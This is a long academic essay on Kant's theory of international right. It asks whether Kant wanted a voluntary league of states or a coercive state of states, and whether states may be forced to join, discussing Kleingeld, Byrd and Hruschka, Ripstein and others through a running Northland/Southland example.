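Many readers think that Kant contradicts himself at 8:357. In *Theory and Practice*, he had scorned people who admit that a principle is right in theory and then excuse themselves from following it in practice. In 1795, he seems to excuse states in the same way. He says that reason gives them only one way out of the state of nature, observes that they don't want to take it, and recommends something else. But a government's unwillingness is only a fact about its behavior, and Kant does not normally let such facts reduce a duty, just as a debtor's reluctance to pay is no reason to halve the debt. Only two years earlier, he had also dismissed the objection that states will never submit.

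Kleingeld collects several versions of this charge. Thomas Pogge called Kant's account "extremely unsettled" and thought Kant tried one argument after another to escape the world state his own theory commits him to. In a 1995 essay, Jürgen Habermas argued that *Toward Perpetual Peace* is full of contradictions and that Kant's principles should have led him to a federation with coercive powers. (Habermas later gave up on a world state for a reason of his own, that the world's people lack the shared identity it would need.) *International Right and Kant's World-Federation* quotes Otfried Höffe's objection that a league lacks the power to enforce its decisions, although Kant's basic thesis is that an impartial third party with enough power must settle legal disputes.

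Thomas Carson went furthest, in an article subtitled *What Kant Should Have Said*. He argued that if reason demands a world state, not every nation has to agree to it. It would be enough for the great powers, or the nuclear powers, to unite and compel the rest. Unlike Carson, most of the other critics would let states join and leave as they please. Kleingeld points out that this is inconsistent, since their case against Kant rests on a strict analogy between states and individuals, who may be compelled.

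The objection is weaker than it first appears as a charge of plain contradiction. The critics are right that unwillingness can't cancel a duty, but Kant never says that it does. He calls the league a surrogate and the refusal to go further a sin. A creditor who accepts half of a debt because the debtor won't pay more at present hasn't conceded that only half was owed. Kant also lets governments delay some reforms, such as the abolition of standing armies (8:347), and Wyrębska-Đermanović uses this to defend him.

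A more serious difficulty, separate from feasibility, is that two passages in Kant's essay seem to conflict. At 8:357, he says that states can leave their lawless condition only by forming a state of states. At 8:385, he writes that a federation whose sole purpose is to avoid war is "the sole rightful condition compatible with the freedom of states". If a league already puts states in a rightful condition, it is hard to see why it is a mere substitute for a state of states, since the members of a substitute would seem still to be at least partly in a state of nature. One could reconcile the passages by reading 8:385 to mean that a league is the most lawful arrangement open to states as long as they insist on keeping their external sovereignty. But Kant doesn't state that condition, and at 8:356 he describes the freedom of states as something the league is meant to secure.

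### Three answers

Interpreters who want to attribute a single coherent position to Kant have to decide which of these texts express his real view and explain away the others.

Some, including Byrd in 1995, say that Kant wanted a state of states and that it is misleading to present him as a supporter of the league. Byrd and Hruschka later built an account of when states may be forced to join. The best evidence for this view is 8:357, together with what Kant says in §61 about provisional rights. A league would not make the village farmer's title conclusive against Southland. Wyrębska-Đermanović identifies a group of recent writers, among them Reglitz and Hirsch, who argue from this point about property that only a world state is enough. Their case is strong as an account of what follows from Kant's principles, but much less convincing as an account of what he recommended, because in both 1795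 and 1797 he explicitly describes a body without coercive power, and in §54 he says that it must not have any.

Others say that Kant wanted only a league. Wyrębska-Đermanović counts Guyer and Varden among them, and Ripstein's proposal of a court without a world government is similar. *International Right and Kant's World-Federation* argues that the league does more than most readers have noticed. On its account, the league makes international law and judges disputes under it, and lacks only an executive to enforce its decisions. States that have common laws and a common judge have left the state of nature, even though nobody can guarantee that they will keep the peace. The sentence at 8:385 fits this reading well. But Kant says at 8:356 that members of the league do not have to subject themselves to public laws, and he goes on to describe a state that joins while acknowledging no superior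 legislative authority, which suggests that the league is not a legislature. The footnote about repentance is also hard to reconcile with this reading, since a league that gave states everything that right requires would leave them with nothing to repent.

Caranti defends the league in a more qualified way. He thinks Kant never stopped believing that only a world republic, or a federation with coercive powers, could guarantee peace. He finds three arguments for the league in Kant: that states don't want anything stronger, that a state of states is contradictory, and that states have a moral personality which rests on the freedom of their citizens. He relies on the third. On his reading, Kant still hopes that states will one day choose to dissolve themselves into something larger, but Caranti admits it is unclear how they could do so without violating the rights of citizens who object.

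Wyrębska-Đermanović tries to avoid choosing between the two by arguing that Kant was answering different questions. On her reading, we arrive at a single republic for all human beings if we consider only the pure concept of right and ignore that many states already exist, but at a voluntary federation if we start from existing states, each with its own legal order. This explains why Kant can sound so different from one passage to the next. It fits 8:357 less well, because there he is discussing existing states and says that reason requires them to form a state of peoples.

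The remaining answer is that Kant wanted the league first and a state of states later. Johann Gottlieb Fichte read the essay this way when he reviewed it in 1796, and Kleingeld is the best-known defender of this reading today. It takes Kant at his word about both the demand of reason and the league, and it explains why he calls the league a "surrogate". Some support comes from 8:358, where Kant hopes that peaceful contact between distant peoples will lead to public laws and so bring humanity closer to a cosmopolitan constitution. But he never says that the league should turn into a state of states. If he thought of it as a stage on the way to something like the American union, §61 would have been the obvious place to say so, but he mentions that union there only to contrast it with his congress.

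## Is the league a first step towards a world federation?

Kleingeld argued in 2004 that Kant wants states to begin with a league and to form a state of states only when they are all willing. She developed this reading in her 2012 book, *Kant and Cosmopolitanism*. Kant never calls the league a stage, so her reading depends on showing that his principles would lead him to recommend it as one.

### Why forcing states differs from forcing individuals

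When Anna makes Ben enter a state with her, neither loses any public law, because they had none. The state may be a bad one, perhaps run by Anna's cousins, the strongest family in the valley, for their own benefit. Kant still counts entering it as progress, because he thinks any legal condition is better than none, even one that only partly accords with right (8:373). He also thinks a despotic state can reform itself into a republic.

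Now suppose that Southland, which has the larger army, forces Northland into a federation. Southland will set the terms. Northland already has courts and perhaps an elected parliament, and a federal government under Southland's control could overrule or abolish them. Kleingeld points out that we have no reason to expect the strongest state to be the most just. Forcing states into a federation can therefore destroy law that people already have, whereas individuals forced into a state had no law to lose. This is how she explains Kant's cryptic remark that states have "outgrown" the coercion of others.

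Kleingeld (2006), in *Defending the Plurality of States*, illustrates the difference with a story. Some people living without government set up a state, X, and tell everyone else to join them or leave them alone. Those who don't want to join move to the woods. Later, because the woods become crowded or because they prefer different laws, the people there set up their own state, Y. X and Y can stay as they are as long as they don't interact. Once they do, they ought to leave the state of nature between them, but X can't tell the citizens of Y to join or go away. Unlike the people X first said this to, they already have laws they made together, and X would be replacing these with its own.

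Her opponent in that essay is Anacharsis Cloots, a Prussian baron who gave up his title, moved to Paris and called himself the Speaker of the Human Race. Cloots argued that if people form states to protect their rights, and separate states leave those rights exposed to war, then everyone should belong to a single republic of individuals, with no member states. He thought a federation couldn't solve the problem, because nobody can make sovereign members obey, and members that give up their sovereignty are no longer states.

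Kleingeld replies that Cloots imagines all human beings leaving the state of nature at once, by one joint decision. If they had, dividing themselves into states would have been a mistake. But people formed states at different times and to some degree independently, so by the time anyone could think about a world republic, many people already had laws of their own. She admits that this account of how states formed fits history only to a small degree. Her argument requires only the weaker claim that citizens of an existing state can have a share in its laws, however the state began.

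### Autonomy or the risk of despotism?

According to Kleingeld, the risk of despotism is not Kant's reason for holding that states should not force one another into a federation. If it were, he would have to approve of force whenever the result was likely to be good. He would then have to let a group of well-governed republics annex a tyrant's country to their union, since the tyrant's subjects would probably be freer afterwards, but he never endorses this.

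She thinks his reason is political autonomy, meaning that citizens together make the laws they live under. Kant says that someone who gives up lawless freedom to live under law finds his freedom undiminished, because his dependence on these laws arises from his own legislating will (6:316). Individuals in a state of nature don't yet have political autonomy, so forcing them into a state can't violate it. But forcing Northland into a federation would override its citizens as lawmakers, even if the federation then governed them well.

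A people living under a despot is the hardest case for this argument. Kleingeld compares them to an abused spouse who wants a divorce. If the authorities dissolved the marriage and immediately imposed a new one, to somebody they believed to be just, they would wrong the victim, who had not agreed to the new marriage. Similarly, people may want to overthrow their king without wanting to join a particular federation, and perhaps they want most to decide for themselves.

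Cloots came up against this in practice. When most of the peoples whom France had set out to liberate did not welcome its armies, he concluded that their despots had impaired their judgment. France would have to free them first, against their will, and they would understand the benefit once it had educated them. (In a later exchange, Bernstein (2014) argues that Kleingeld has mistaken Kant's reasons for opposing forced union, while Kleingeld, in *Patriotism, Peace and Poverty* (2014), insists that his opposition has no exceptions.)

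The autonomy argument explains why nobody may force Northland to join a federation. It doesn't explain why states that join willingly should get only a league, because a people that votes for a binding federation is exercising its autonomy. To explain that, Kleingeld relies on Kant's observation that states do not want a federation. She takes him to mean that a federation they reject can't hold back war now, while a league can at least begin to do so.

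On Kleingeld's account, Kant would have no objection if a few willing neighbouring states founded a small federation. This is harder to reconcile with §54, where Kant says that the alliance must involve no sovereign power and makes no exception for when its members want one. Kleingeld has to read §54 as describing only the first stage.

### Should states remain separate?

On Kleingeld's reading, the "contradiction" at 8:354 is that a single world state would leave international right with no separate states to govern, so a state of states remains a coherent goal. But a critic could answer that Kant should have given up international right. If reason demands a state of states, preserving a branch of law that needs states to be separate seems to have little point. Kant even had a word for the law of a state of states, *Völkerstaatsrecht* (6:311).

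Kleingeld finds Kant's answer in the remark, also at 8:354, that states "should not fuse together into one". Kant uses the same language at 8:367 when he attacks universal monarchy, so she thinks he fears absorption by an empire, not federation. She adds that if Kant opposed every surrender of external sovereignty, we would expect him to criticise the American union when he mentions it in §61, but he doesn't.

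This is plausible but not conclusive. Kant's stated reason at 8:354 is that many peoples within one state would make up only one people, which seems as true of peoples who joined by treaty as of peoples an emperor conquered. §61 also raises a difficulty, because Kant says there that the rights of nations become conclusive only in a universal union of states. If that union is one state, international right would be complete only in a body that left it nothing to govern. Kleingeld could reply that Northland's claim to the village would become settled under federal law, as Anna's claim to her field does when she and Ben enter a state.

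### From less war to a voluntary federation

Kant gives few details about how states would get from a league to a federation, and Kleingeld assembles the route from several of Kant's works. First, as wars become more expensive, governments have a self-interested reason to avoid them, and despots who go on fighting exhaust themselves. Kant thought this had happened in France, where Louis XVI ran out of money, turned to the people for help and thereby handed them sovereignty. Citizens of a republic have to pay for its wars, so he expected them to be slower to start one. A powerful republic could then become the centre of a league.

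If the league prevents even some wars, its members can spend less on armies and more on educating their citizens. They can also reform their own constitutions, which is difficult for a government under threat. Better institutions make peace more secure, and a longer peace allows more reform. Kant expects people in different countries to converge gradually on principles (8:367), which Kleingeld takes to include republican government and human rights. They come to accept peace as right, having first accepted it because it was useful. At that point, she thinks, states can voluntarily form a federation. In his drafts for the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant adds that once laws protect people's outward freedom, their moral dispositions come alive and they obey the laws more readily (23:354–355).

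Kant changed his mind about whether domestic or international progress has to come first. In 1784 he said that no state could perfect its constitution before states had lawful relations with one another, and in 1793 he suggested the reverse. By 1795, as Kleingeld reads him, he thought neither could be complete without the other (8:349). This fits her account, in which small improvements at home and abroad make one another possible. It also means a government can't put off joining a league until every other state has become a republic.

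Some of the best textual support for a gradual approach comes from *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793), where Kant warns that a "premature" fusion of states would do harm by coming before people had become morally better (6:123). The word "premature" implies that there could be a right time for fusion. However, Kleingeld elsewhere takes "fusion" to mean absorption into an empire, so the passage may not be about the kind of federation she thinks Kant wants.

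### Would peaceful republics need a federation?

Kleingeld herself raises a puzzle about this route. If self-interest turns states into republics, and republics are naturally peaceful, then a league of republics might end war for good, and nobody would need a federation.

The American political scientist Michael Doyle gave the first part of this some support in 1983 by showing that democracies had not fought wars against one another. But democracies are no less likely to go to war with non-democracies than non-democracies are to go to war with each other. Kleingeld suggests some reasons for this that Kant overlooked. Citizens of a very powerful country may calculate that they will gain from attacking a weak one. Their representatives may come from a different social class from the people who fight, and governments can use propaganda to win support for a war. A peace that depends on citizens'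 calculations may therefore end when the balance of power changes.

Her more important answer holds even if republics are peaceful. Suppose Northland and Southland both become model republics that never intend to fight again. They still disagree about the village, and neither has to accept the other's judgment. Kleingeld thinks that Kant's argument at 6:312, that even good people need a state, also applies to law-abiding peoples, who may have prejudices they don't recognise or see only one side of a question. On her view, they too need a settlement that someone can enforce.

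She uses this against Rawls. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls describes an ideal world in which just peoples belong to a loose confederation and have no reason to go to war. Kleingeld asks how they would settle their disputes. If the confederation can make and enforce binding rulings, its members lose much of the independence Rawls wants them to keep. If it can't, even well-ordered peoples have no means of settling a serious disagreement.

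Kleingeld also examines how Rawls reaches this result. Rawls asks what principles people would choose in an "original position", an imaginary situation in which they don't know facts about themselves that might bias their choice. He applies this test first to individuals within a society and then to representatives of whole peoples. The individuals choose to live under common laws, but the representatives refuse to, because Rawls assumes that peoples have a fundamental interest in remaining independent. Kleingeld finds this strange, since she would expect peoples to have a fundamental interest in a common legal system too. She is also puzzled that Rawls rejects world government as despotic even though his theory assumes favourable conditions and full compliance with just rules.

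Nevertheless, she defends his two stages against critics who want a single original position for everyone on earth. These critics see states mainly as sources of oppression and privilege, but citizens of a just democracy have a stake in the institutions through which they govern themselves. A theory of global justice should take account of this stake, and she thinks it can do so without reducing what rich countries owe to poor ones. Autonomy therefore gives peoples a reason to stay distinct, but not to refuse a federation they could enter freely.

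Rawls could reply that friendly peoples can live with an unsettled border. That isn't good enough on Kant's premises, but Rawls doesn't have to accept them. Kleingeld allows that Rawls's followers might find another argument against a world federation, but she objects that they can't get one from Kant.

### Katz on the essay of 1784

In *Kant's changing cosmopolitanism* (2009), Kleingeld finds a coercive federation in the seventh proposition of *Idea for a Universal History*. But Katz (2018), in *Kant's 'Bund'*, argues that Kant's ideal was a voluntary congress even when he wrote that essay.

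Katz grants that the seventh proposition describes a coercive federation, but he thinks Kant is predicting what states will try on the way to something better, and that Kleingeld mistakes this for a claim about what they ought to establish. He compares it to human unsociability. Kant thinks nature uses people's quarrels to develop their talents, but he doesn't conclude that people ought to quarrel. On Katz's view, Kant states the ideal in the eighth proposition, which describes a constitution that is perfect both internally and externally, and its external part is a congress like the one in the *Doctrine of Right*. Katz thus reverses Kleingeld's order, since he thinks a coercive federation comes before the voluntary body that is Kant's goal.

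Katz is right that a prediction is not yet a duty, and that the word *Bund* is too ambiguous to show which kind of body Kant meant. But the eighth proposition doesn't state whether the perfect constitution would have force behind it. He takes his evidence that it would not from the works of 1795 and 1797, so he has to assume that Kant already held the same view in 1784, which is the point in dispute. He leaves the positive argument for another paper. Even if he were right, the demand for a state of states at 8:357 would still need explaining, because his objection covers only the 1784 essay.

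### Who decides that the time has come?

Another difficulty is that Kant doesn't explain, as Kleingeld concedes, how to tell when states are ready to move from a league to a federation. She suggests that he may not have thought the question urgent, because at one point he expected the whole process to take thousands of years (25:696–697). The question matters more for governments today. If a federation becomes permissible only when peoples want it, and a government can always say that its people don't want it yet, then no state ever clearly fails in its duty by staying in the league. Kleingeld advises that, for now, bodies such as the United Nations should gain new powers only through fully democratic processes, but governments can't use this advice to judge when they have waited too long.

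The route from a league to a world federation also relies on a belief in progress. Kant supported that belief by arguing that we may view nature as arranged for human development, citing evidence such as the driftwood that reaches treeless Arctic coasts and the camels that carry people across deserts. Kleingeld stresses that Kant offered this as an assumption to guide inquiry and encourage moral effort, and didn't claim to know it. If the assumption is false, states still have their duty, but there is less reason to see the league as a step towards a world federation.

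Even steady progress might stop short of a federation. Fear of war first drives states into the league, but the better the league works, the less they have to fear. By the last step, agreement about what right requires would be almost the only thing moving them towards a federation. Kant hoped for such agreement, but he gave much more detailed reasons for expecting states to form a league.

Another problem is that a state's people may have had no say in its refusal to join. Kleingeld claims that her argument holds whatever a state's motives for refusing. This is convincing if the state is a republic and its parliament votes against joining. But in an absolute monarchy, the refusal may come from a king who wants to keep his army, and respecting his decision does nothing for his subjects' autonomy. Her comparison with the abused spouse shows only that outsiders shouldn't choose a federation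 for the subjects either, not that the king speaks for them. Also, the authorities in her example are right to dissolve the first marriage, whereas Kant forbids states to interfere by force in one another's constitutions.

Even among republics, it is unclear whose consent a world federation would need. Shell, in a review of *Kant and Cosmopolitanism*, asks whether a world government with coercive powers would need the agreement of every person on earth or only that of the elected representatives of all nations. If everyone had to agree, one person could block the federation forever. If representatives could decide, they would be ending the independence of a rightful state on behalf of citizens who might object. Kant's republics do make their laws through representatives, and §55 lets representatives consent to war on the citizens' behalf, so it would be odd if they could never consent to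 a common court. But a later parliament can make peace, whereas the members of a federation on the American model, as Kant describes it, can't dissolve it.

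## May states be forced to join?

Kleingeld and Byrd and Hruschka agree that Kant's goal is a state of states and that a league may come first, but they disagree about whether a state may force others to join. Suppose Northland's parliament votes for a common court with Southland, and Southland's king refuses. On Kleingeld's reading of Kant, Northland can only try to persuade him. Byrd and Hruschka think Northland may make him join, by war if necessary. *In Defense of Kant's League of States* (Mikalsen 2010) reports their claim, from a 2008 article, that any state "may use force to coerce" the others to move to a state of states.

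In *Kant's Doctrine of Right*, their commentary published two years later, Byrd and Hruschka describe the goal as one republican constitution over all the nation states in the world. It would work much like the constitution of a single people, so Southland would share in making the common law and would have to obey the common court when it lost. They also hold that a rightful condition and a state of peace are the same thing. If they are right, states in a league whose members may ignore its rulings are not yet at peace, even when they aren't fighting.

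### The claim Kant did not repeat

The main obstacle to this reading is Kant's claim in 1795 that states have "outgrown" the coercion of others because they already have a legal constitution (8:355–356). Byrd and Hruschka point out that he doesn't repeat it in the *Doctrine of Right* and infer that he had changed his mind. They also think it was a poor claim, since one state's constitution can't govern its relations with other states.

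They are right that a state's own constitution doesn't make a common law between states unnecessary. Northland's parliament can pass a law that gives it the village, but the people of Southland had no vote on that law. Kant defines a person's outward freedom as the authority to obey only those external laws to which he has been able to consent (8:350). He adds that under equal laws nobody can legally bind others without accepting a law by which they could bind him in the same way. A Northland statute about the border meets neither condition.

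But Kant doesn't argue that it does. He says that states have outgrown the coercion by which others would bring them under a wider constitution "according to others' conception of right". This fairly describes what would happen if Southland's army crossed the river and its lawyers drafted a federal constitution for both kingdoms. Byrd and Hruschka could reply that Northland could have consented to a properly republican constitution. That may be so, but with no court over the two kingdoms, the invader would decide whether the constitution was properly republican.

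How much Kant's silence in 1797 proves depends on how one reads the *Doctrine of Right* alongside his earlier essays. Byrd and Hruschka think the essays are of very limited use for interpreting the book, because the discrepancies are large and the book is Kant's final statement. They also rely on a remark in its preface that the last parts follow easily from the earlier ones (6:209), which encourages them to extend to states what Kant says about individuals. But Kant offers that remark as one of two reasons for having worked less thoroughly on the last parts. The other is that public right was then so much discussed that he could justify postponing a decisive judgment on it. This hardly sounds like a final statement, and an omission from parts that Kant admits to having treated less thoroughly is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

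The idea of compelling other peoples predates 1797. In the 1795 footnote about lawless neighbours (8:349), Kant demands that a person or "a people" either enter a common legal condition or go away. The German verb for the demand, *nötigen*, can also mean "compel". He then states as a postulate that all people who can influence one another must belong to some civil constitution. This principle seems to permit what Byrd and Hruschka say he permits, but a few pages later he exempts states from it. Since he gives a reason for the exemption, it looks more like a deliberate limit than a slip he later corrected.

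### The evidence from 1797

Besides arguing from an omission, Byrd and Hruschka cite §55, where Kant mentions the original right of free states to make war on one another and adds in a parenthesis that their aim may "perhaps" be to bring about a condition closer to a rightful one (6:345). Mikalsen reports that they take this as evidence that a state may fight to bring another under common law, and that they find further support in what Kant says about a state's rights before, during and after a war.

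This is the best single phrase for their view, but it is only an aside, qualified by "perhaps", in a sentence that introduces the separate question of what right a government has to use its own subjects in a war. Kant also does not say that the better condition would be a state of states, or that the loser would have to join anything. A war might bring states closer to a rightful condition just by disarming an aggressor. In §60, where he permits the most force, he lets the victors make an unjust enemy's people adopt a less warlike constitution. If he thought the victors could also make them enter a federation, this would have been the natural place to say so.

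Byrd and Hruschka's other argument starts from Kant's description of states as moral persons. They claim that states can therefore acquire something like an individual's rights to property, to the performance of contracts, and to a certain status in relation to others (family rights, in an individual's case). Northland holds its territory somewhat as Anna holds her field, and it has claims under treaties as she does under a contract. If Anna may compel Ben to enter a state because her ownership would otherwise remain provisional, then Northland should be able to compel Southland for the same reason.

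But Kant also uses the idea of a moral person to protect states from one another. His second preliminary article forbids one state to acquire another by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift. He says that a state is a society of human beings with its own roots, like a tree trunk, and that grafting it onto another state destroys it as a moral person and treats it as a thing (8:344). When Anna makes Ben enter a state with her, he is still a person afterwards. Whether Northland would still be one after a forced union depends on the terms, which the stronger state would set. This doesn't refute Byrd and Hruschka, since a federation isn't an annexation. But they need more than the premise that states are persons to conclude that others may compel a state as Anna may compel Ben.

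In the *Doctrine of Right* itself, Kant also rejects two arguments for using force to spread law. At 6:266 he asks whether Europeans may found colonies by force in order to bring peoples without a state into a rightful condition. He calls this a veil for injustice that would sanction any means to a good end. Byrd and Hruschka could fairly reply that the colonists chose to move next to these peoples, whereas Northland and Southland can't avoid each other. At 6:353, however, Kant considers a more general excuse, that the whole earth might still be lawless if people had always had scruples about using force to establish law. He rejects it and compares it with the excuse of revolutionaries who want to be unjust once in order to put justice on a firm footing afterwards. A king who started a war to found a federation would need much the same excuse.

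### Presuming that other states are dangerous

Byrd and Hruschka's reading of states follows from their account of individuals. On that account, Anna may presume the worst of Ben, and use force against him before he has done anything, until he gives security by submitting to coercive law. His submission, in words that Varden quotes, "cancels the right to exercise preventive defense".

Applied to kingdoms, the reasoning is that Northland can't know what Southland's king intends and can't rely on his promises. If he submits to a court backed by an army, he can't change his mind and attack without facing that army. If he only joins a league, he can leave it just before he attacks. A league therefore doesn't give the security that Byrd and Hruschka have in mind, and its members would keep their right of preventive defence. The presumption would also explain why Kant, in §56, lets a state attack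 a neighbour that has merely become formidable. Mikalsen reports that Byrd and Hruschka think Kant changed his mind on this too after 1795, though Mikalsen isn't entirely convinced that he did.

The argument is much weaker as a case for union than as a case for defence. Varden's objection about individuals, that a right to strike first isn't a right to make someone join a state, applies at least as strongly to kingdoms. If Southland masses troops at the river, Northland may have to destroy their boats and guns, but that would make it safer without a common constitution. It could also fortify its bank of the river or find allies. Kant says that states may at least ally against one that borrows without limit for its foreign quarrels (8:346), because its bankruptcy would injure them too, but he doesn't say that they may absorb it or make it join them.

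The presumption also applies in both directions. Southland has to presume that Northland is dangerous, and being invaded by Northland in order to found a federation would not make it feel safer. A common court gives both kingdoms security only if neither controls the force that carries out its rulings, and immediately after a conquest, the conqueror controls that force. A forced federation would therefore at first fail to provide the security that was supposed to justify it, at least for the state that lost the war. It might provide that security later, if the conqueror gave up control, but until then the loser would be relying on the conqueror's good will, which the presumption forbids.

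It is also doubtful whether the presumption explains the duty to leave the state of nature even for individuals. *Human Nature and the Right to Coerce in Kant's Doctrine of Right* grants that §42, from which Byrd and Hruschka take the presumption, seems to support them, but argues that Kant doesn't explain the duty there. His explanation at 6:312 doesn't depend on bad character. If the same is true of states, they need a common judge even when none of them is dangerous. But a peaceful disagreement about a village is a poor reason for starting a war, which would certainly destroy some people's rights in order to settle others.

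Mikalsen rejects forced union for a reason that doesn't depend on how states behave. He argues that individuals may compel one another because they can't have rightful relations at all without a public authority. Once people have such an authority at home, that reason no longer applies to them in the same way, even if their states still lack rightful relations with one another. So the argument that justifies Anna in compelling Ben doesn't justify Southland in compelling a people who already live under public law.

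### Cloots and Carson

If Northland may compel Southland to join, the enlarged federation may also compel its new neighbours. By the same argument, it may keep expanding until it covers the whole earth. It would then be as large as the republic that Cloots hoped revolutionary France would create, although Cloots's republic would have had no member states.

This is a problem for Byrd and Hruschka, who keep existing states as members of their federation. If Northland's constitution doesn't protect it from being forced to join, it is unclear why the federation should have to preserve that constitution afterwards. The federal government could abolish Northland's parliament if it had good reason to think it could protect the farmers there better. Byrd and Hruschka might answer that their one constitution is for nation states and so presupposes them. But to explain why there should still be nation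 states, they would need to give some weight to the laws a people has already made for itself, and that would also count against forcing the people to join.

Cloots's example also shows why it matters who forces states to join. He attributed resistance to French armies to despotism, so no refusal could count against the liberators. If any state may use force on its own judgment, a government with much worse intentions could reason the same way. A weak state with a just claim against a strong one, meanwhile, could make little use of this right.

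In 1988, Carson proposed that the great powers unite and compel the others to join. According to Mikalsen, Carson assumed that a full-scale nuclear war was likely soon, and would therefore have preferred even a global tyranny to Kant's voluntary league.

Anyone who shares that assumption will find the preference hard to dismiss, since a tyranny can at least end and its subjects may live to see better laws. But the argument no longer has much to do with Kant's duty of right. Kant doesn't allow people to force others into a state merely because everyone would be better off, so he would need a different principle to allow forcing states into a union for that reason. The proposal also assumes that the nuclear powers would unite voluntarily, which is the hardest step. If the danger comes from them, the union must include them, and nobody can force a nuclear power to join without risking the war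 that the union is meant to prevent. Carson's plan would then force the states without nuclear weapons to join, but this would add much less to everyone's safety.

### Bernstein and Kleingeld on exceptions

Alyssa Bernstein agrees with Kleingeld that Kant opposes war as a means to peace, but in 2014 she questioned Kleingeld's explanation of why Kant would oppose forcing a state into a federation. She reads Kleingeld as saying that this would be paternalistic, meaning that it would coerce people for their own good, and she thinks this is the wrong reason.

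Kleingeld's argument from political autonomy applies whatever the invader's motive, because an invader who imposes a federal constitution overrides the citizens as lawmakers. Northland wants Southland in a federation because it has an unsettled claim to a village, and perhaps because it is afraid. It isn't trying to improve the Southlanders' lives, so an objection only to forcing people for their own benefit would not apply to its plan. Kleingeld can accept that Northland is acting for itself and still say that it wrongs the Southlanders.

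But forcing a state to join overrides its people as lawmakers only to the extent that they make its laws, and states differ greatly in this. Bernstein considers four cases, ranging from a republic to a brutal regime. Kleingeld's argument is strongest for a republic, where a vote against joining exercises the autonomy she wants to protect. Under a brutal regime, the people have little autonomy to protect beyond the chance to make their own laws one day, and the regime itself may be the main threat to that chance.

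Under Bernstein's own test, coercion must be necessary and those who use it must have the authority to do so. Forcing a peaceful republic into a federation would usually be unnecessary, since there are other ways to deal with a neighbour that negotiates and keeps its treaties. Necessity may be easy to show against a regime that is massacring its subjects or preparing to attack. Authority is harder to show, because in a state of nature no state has authority over another. A coalition of neighbours has more soldiers than a single neighbour and may well be less partial, but the target hasn't agreed to its judgment either.

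One could reduce this obstacle by denying that a brutal regime is a state. Byrd and Hruschka say something like this about revolution, which they think Kant forbids only in a juridical state and not in "a despotic construct that simply calls itself a 'state.'" If such a regime has no legal constitution, outsiders who intervene can't be destroying one. Kant allows something similar in a civil war. When a state has split into two parts that each claim the whole, he says that an outside power may help one of them without interfering in another state's constitution, because the country is in anarchy (8:346). But he immediately adds that while the internal struggle is undecided, outsiders who step in violate the rights of an independent people and make the autonomy of all states insecure. Even where outsiders may help, he doesn't say that they may take the country into a federation afterwards.

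Kleingeld replied that Kant's opposition to forced membership permits no exceptions. The rule is less rigid than it can seem in the case of a brutal regime, because other states may still resist the regime's armies and, on Kant's view, may go quite far in disarming an unjust enemy. It forbids only the further step of making the regime's people citizens of a federation that they didn't choose. The rule also has a practical advantage. Without a common judge, an exception for brutal regimes would let each powerful state decide which regimes were brutal, and a government that wanted a province could probably find evidence to justify taking it. The drawback is that an unelected ruler can keep his subjects outside a federation that they would gladly join.

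### Forcing a state into a league

Bernstein also argues that forcing a state to join Kant's league is self-defeating, because members are free to leave. This argument doesn't depend on paternalism or autonomy.

Suppose Southland defeats Northland in a war and makes it sign the league's treaty. The next day, Northland announces that it is leaving, as §54 permits. If Southland lets it go, the war has achieved only one day of membership. If Southland sends its army back, Northland isn't free to leave, so the two kingdoms no longer have the kind of league Kant describes. Instead, the stronger state commands the weaker one, without even a common law to limit its demands.

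Part of the case for coercion might still hold. States could perhaps press Northland to attend a single meeting, where its ministers would have to hear Southland's evidence and might agree to a compromise. Trade sanctions might be enough to get Northland to attend, and it wouldn't matter if it left afterwards. But the compromise would still depend on Northland's agreement, as would anything the league did later.

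Members of a state of states can't leave at will, so Bernstein's point doesn't apply to one. Byrd and Hruschka's right to compel therefore makes sense only if states are compelled to join a body with its own courts and force, which is the kind of body Byrd and Hruschka think Kant had in mind. But this is hard to reconcile with the *Doctrine of Right*, the work on which they rely most. The body Kant recommends there is one that states join if they wish and leave when they like (6:345, 6:350–351). If he also meant to give states a right to force one another into a union, that union can't be the only one he recommends there.

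## Would a court without a world government be enough?

Ripstein thinks that states can leave their state of nature without a world government, so nobody needs a right to force them into one. In his view, they lack a court. Northland and Southland would take their quarrel over the village to this court, as neighbours take a boundary dispute to a judge, but they would have no common parliament and no common army to enforce the ruling. Ripstein set out this reading briefly in *Force and Freedom* (2009) and returned to parts of it in a 2019 article on private law analogies and in *Kant and the Law of War* (2021).

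Some readers think Kant gave up on a world state because it would be too large to govern or because rulers would never agree to it. The blog post *Ripstein and International Right* (2010) emphasises that Ripstein thinks Kant objected to a world state on principle. If Ripstein is right, better communications and more willing rulers would not remove Kant's objection.

### Why states might need only a judge

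Ripstein gives three reasons why individuals must leave the state of nature, but he finds only one of them, the lack of a common judge, in Kant's discussion of states. At 6:256, Kant tells individuals that they need not leave other people's things alone without a guarantee that others will show the same restraint. According to Mikalsen, Ripstein observes that Kant never tells states this. The omission is weak evidence, like the one Byrd and Hruschka relied on, but Ripstein also gives two reasons why Kant should have left the claim out.

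One concerns territory. Anna's field is separate from her. She can walk away from it or sell it, and by acquiring it she gave everyone else a new duty to keep off. She never acquired her body, and Ben had a duty not to hit her before she had done anything, whether or not he trusted her not to hit him. Ripstein thinks a state's territory is like a body. It "is just the spatial manifestation of the state", in a phrase Mikalsen quotes. Northland can't leave its valleys, so a Southland army that marches into them does to Northland what Ben does to Anna when he pushes her off the land she is standing on.

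If this is right, Northland needs no common legislature to make its claim to its territory binding, because the claim didn't impose a new duty on anyone. It needs no common executive either, because Southland has to keep out even if nobody guarantees that Northland will do the same. If Southland invades anyway, Northland may fight back, as Anna may fight off Ben. Mikalsen adds that Byrd and Hruschka's argument then lacks a premise. On Kant's account, people may compel one another to enter a state because it must be possible to own things. If states don't own their territory, that reason gives Northland no right to compel Southland.

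Ripstein's other reason is that states have no private purposes. Anna may plough her field for profit or to annoy Ben, but a state exists to maintain a legal order among its citizens and may act only for that purpose. Mikalsen infers that a genuine state can't wage an aggressive war, since it would be risking the legal order for the sake of something else. A king who invades Southland for its silver mines is misusing the state's offices, much as a judge who sells verdicts misuses a court.

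Even states that fight only in self-defence may end up fighting each other. Suppose Northland moves troops to the river because it thinks Southland is about to attack. Southland takes this as preparation for an invasion and crosses the river first. Each believes that the other is the aggressor. The kingdoms therefore need a judge to decide which of them is right, as well as where the border runs. Ripstein identifies this judge as the congress of §61, where states would settle their disputes "as if by a lawsuit".

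### Is territory really like a body?

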